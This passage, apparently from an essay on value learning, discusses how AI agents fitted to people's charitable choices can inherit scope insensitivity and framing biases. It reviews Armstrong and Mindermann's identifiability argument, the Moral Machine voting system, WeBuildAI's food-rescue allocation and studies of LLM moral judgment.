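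The donor's gift also depends on what she can spare, which is irrelevant to how an agent should divide money already set aside for charity. And because she saw only one appeal, her gift doesn't show which appeal she would have put first. In Kogut and Ritov's research, an agent fitted to gifts from people who saw only one appeal would favour the single sick child, although most people chose the group when they had to choose between the two, as the agent would.

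Donation totals are no better, because they also reflect news coverage. An agent trained on them could learn to favour earthquake relief over relief for food shortages because earthquakes get more television coverage.

### Adding people up

Many fitted models avoid scope insensitivity by using a linear sum, in which each additional person adds the same value. This fixes β at 1 without estimating it from the data.

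The bird survey illustrates how such a model can lose people's insensitivity to scope. The best straight line through the survey's three average offers starts at about $78.60 and rises by about half a cent for every 100 birds. Models of choices between two options usually leave out the starting amount because it is the same for both options and cancels out. Without the starting amount, the line gives $9.31 for 200,000 birds and 9 cents for 2,000, a ratio of 100 to 1, although respondents had offered only 10% more for the larger number.

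If insensitivity is a mistake, this correction is useful, but it comes from the developer, not the data. It is also incomplete, because each bird's weight is still tiny compared with the weights of other features. If a photograph added 50 cents to people's offers, the agent would value the photograph more than 10,000 birds.

### Choices don't separate values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a developer could not determine from any amount of data whether people really care little about numbers or care but fail to act on it. They describe a person with two unknowns, a reward function that represents what she wants and a planner that turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. We observe only the actions, and any reward function could produce them when paired with some planner.

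Suppose a woman offers $10 to save one sick child and $10 to save eight, when the total cost of treatment is the same. The table lists five explanations for her offers, each of which predicts the same gifts.

| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| As many children as possible to recover | She overlooks numbers when she sees one appeal |
| The satisfaction of giving | She chooses well |
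| To do exactly what she does, for its own sake | She chooses perfectly |
| Nothing | She would give $10 whatever she wanted |
| To avoid doing what she does | She always picks the worst option by her own standards |

The last three are absurd, but observation can't rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the agent already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching her longer would give the agent no new information.

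When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The absurd accounts are very simple by this measure, because each needs only a description of the person's behaviour and one short rule. A realistic account also has to specify her biases in detail, including how strong they are and when they appear. This measure also barely separates an account from one in which she wants the opposite and pursues it as badly as possible, since the reversal adds little more than two minus signs.

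Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic accounts are complex, and they support this with mostly qualitative arguments. The conjecture seems right for helping, since nobody has a short rule for when people overlook numbers. Inference may still work despite their result, because no developer searches through every conceivable account. But a developer who excludes the absurd ones has made an assumption about people that doesn't come from the data, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption.

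### What assumptions and comparisons can add

The most common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning they usually choose what they value most but make random errors. A developer can fit a reward function under this assumption, but the function will include people's systematic errors as if they were preferences. If most people overlook how many would be helped, the function will give that number little weight, as if people cared little about it.

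A developer can instead specify the form of the error. For example, she might assume that people show their real concern for numbers when they compare groups side by side, and that seeing one appeal at a time weakens their response. She then estimates one exponent from the comparisons and a smaller one from the single appeals. The agent uses the smaller exponent to predict how much money an appeal will raise and the larger one to decide whom to help. Other researchers have handled impatience and short-sighted planning the same way, by specifying the form of the bias and estimating it together with the person's preferences.

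This is a good reply to the practical problem, but it doesn't solve the theoretical one. The same data fit the opposite explanation, in which people express their values when they respond to a single appeal, and comparing appeals distorts them. Philosophical arguments about whether insensitivity is a mistake can help decide between the two explanations, but the choices can't. Asking people which of their judgments they stand by gives more evidence, though Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

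People often agree on who is behaving irrationally. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some normative assumptions, which an agent could perhaps use without solving the whole problem.

### Votes on a self-driving car

The Moral Machine website asks people which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should sacrifice. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used about 18 million of these choices, from 1.3 million people, to build a system that makes such decisions. They fitted a utility function to each person's choices and averaged the weights across everyone.

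Each function is a weighted sum of 23 features. Two describe whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians and whether they are crossing legally. Another 20 count the characters of each type, such as men, pregnant women, female doctors and dogs, and the last is the total number of characters. Three women therefore count three times as much as one. The total can't capture a separate response to the number of characters, because it is the sum of the other 20 counts. Raising the total's weight by one and lowering the weight of each of those counts by one would leave every prediction unchanged.

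The formula also implies that people find it as easy to choose between 101 and 102 women as between one and two. That is hard to believe, but dilemmas involving only a carful of passengers and a few pedestrians can't test it. The system would apply the same weights to a crowd of hundreds only because the formula allows it. The formula doesn't represent names, so the system could not learn a preference for an identified victim.

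Noothigattu and colleagues report that, when choosing between two options, the averaged model picks the same winner as a vote among the 1.3 million fitted functions 98.2% of the time. This figure does not measure agreement with people's real choices. Each function was fitted to about 14 choices, which they acknowledge may be too few. In their simulations with 20 features, functions fitted to 30 choices from each voter identified the true winner among five options 74.6% of the time.

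Averaging the weights respondents give to different factors should cancel much of the noise from careless or poorly informed answers, because one respondent's random error offsets another's. But averaging won't correct an error that most respondents share. If most of them give too little weight to the number of people affected, the average will too.

### Sixty meals and a thousand clients

Another fitted system was designed for a real charity, 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh, which collects surplus food from shops and sends volunteers to deliver it to organizations such as shelters and food pantries. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) designed an algorithm that recommends which organization should get each donation. Charity staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organizations helped to build it. Participants chose between pairs of imaginary recipients, and the researchers fitted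 a linear utility function to each person's choices. For each donation, the algorithm counts the output of each fitted function as a vote.

One feature is size, the number of clients an organization serves in a month, from 0 to 1,000. In a linear function, an increase from 20 clients to 120 adds as much value as an increase from 820 to 920. But size measures how many people are in need, not how many a donation helps. A typical donation, a carload of food, provides about 60 meals whether the pantry has 200 clients or 1,000. Size matters mainly at the bottom of the range, where a small group may not eat everything before it spoils. One participant worked for an after-school programme with only 20 clients a month.

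A sensible value curve would therefore rise at first and then flatten, even though this resembles scope insensitivity. An agent that gave steadily more weight to larger organizations would be wrong. A linear sum can correct scope insensitivity only if it counts the people the decision will help.

Participants disagreed about how an organization's size should count, and gave it low priority. Among the charity's staff, some favoured mid-sized organizations and others larger ones. A linear function can't represent a preference for the middle, and would probably give size a weight near zero for such a person, as if it didn't matter to them. Lee and colleagues tried more flexible methods, including neural networks, but the linear functions predicted choices best. This is weak evidence about how preferences vary with size, because size had too little influence on choices to affect overall accuracy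 much.

Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and 15 of them chose between their rules and the function fitted to their choices. For the 14 people with complete data, the fitted functions predicted an average of 83% of answers to new questions, and the rules predicted 78%. Ten of the 15 preferred the fitted function, and five preferred their rules. One of the five rejected a function that predicted 90% of his answers in favour of rules that predicted 76%, because he thought policy should follow principles and not case-by-case decisions. This is an example of the identification problem, because the function described his behaviour better but he didn't accept that it described his values.

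Whether people compared pairs or wrote rules also affected what they cared about. Many said that comparing pairs felt emotional because it made them think of real organizations, while one volunteer called writing rules "robotic". A staff member prioritized travel time when she compared pairs, but income and poverty when she wrote rules. A volunteer who had sometimes favoured large organizations and sometimes small ones decided while writing rules that size should not matter, and then answered new comparisons with that in mind.

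When Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on five months of past donations, it spread them more evenly than the staff had. The Gini index, which is 0 when every organization gets the same number of donations and 100 when one gets them all, was 42 for the algorithm and 68 for the staff. But the index doesn't account for how many people each organization serves. If a programme with 20 clients and a pantry with 500 receive the same number of donations, the programme gets 25 times as many meals per client.

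Other researchers have reused the data. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) uses the fitted functions of 18 participants as realistic examples of people's interests. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses 45 choices from each of 19 participants and records only the difference between the two organizations on each feature. A difference of 100 clients could come from a choice between 20 and 120 or between 820 and 920, so a model trained only on differences can't learn that the same difference matters more between small organizations.

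### Asking questions that suit the agent's job

Developers can avoid some of these problems by changing what they ask people to do. If the agent will divide a budget, people should also divide a budget, with money that isn't their own and the options shown side by side. Each option should state how many people it will help and what it costs. Lee and colleagues left out organizations' types and addresses because these can suggest clients' race, gender or age and bias people's answers. A developer could leave out names and photographs for the same reason.

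Side-by-side questions won't remove every distortion. In Jenni and Loewenstein's study, for example, people still preferred saving everyone in a small group when they compared the options directly. A developer who thinks the number of people at risk is irrelevant can leave it out, but that is another normative assumption.

Asking people which group they would help also doesn't show how much more they value that group. Noothigattu and colleagues warn that choosing a young patient over an old one 90% of the time doesn't make the young patient nine times as valuable. To estimate β, a researcher could offer a choice between saving one child for certain and a chance of saving seven. Someone who finds a 50% chance equally good values seven children twice as much as one, so her exponent is ln 2 / ln 7, or about 0.36. This assumes that she weights outcomes in proportion to their probability, which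 many people don't. Repeating the question with 70 and 700 children would show whether a single exponent fits.

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to choose between pairs of life stories. They varied income, age at death and other details independently, which let them estimate how much income people would trade for a longer life. A study of helping could vary the number of people, whether anyone is named and the chance of success in the same way, so that β and γ could be estimated separately, which the comparison between Rokia and the famine statistics did not allow.

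Abdel Haq and colleagues also gave the stories to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Its choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did, and they estimate that it identified the majority preference in 86% to 92% of pairs, though these were choices about people's own lives. Such results may tempt developers to replace human raters with a cheaper model, which would reproduce people's shared mistakes if it reproduced their preferences accurately.

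Developers should also test how the finished agent responds when the presentation changes. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 language models and 132 people dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, with and without vivid descriptions of suffering. The descriptions made people about 10 percentage points more likely to break the rule, and they moved most of the models in the same direction. But models that agreed with people on the plain versions didn't necessarily shift on the same dilemmas as people. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the plain dilemmas and a small open model, OpenHermes, on only 35%, but OpenHermes matched people's shifts slightly better. The survey covered only 20 dilemmas, so the ranking of individual models is uncertain. An agent that divides money well among plainly described causes could still behave differently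 once one description includes a child's story. Developers can check this by running the same allocation with and without the story.
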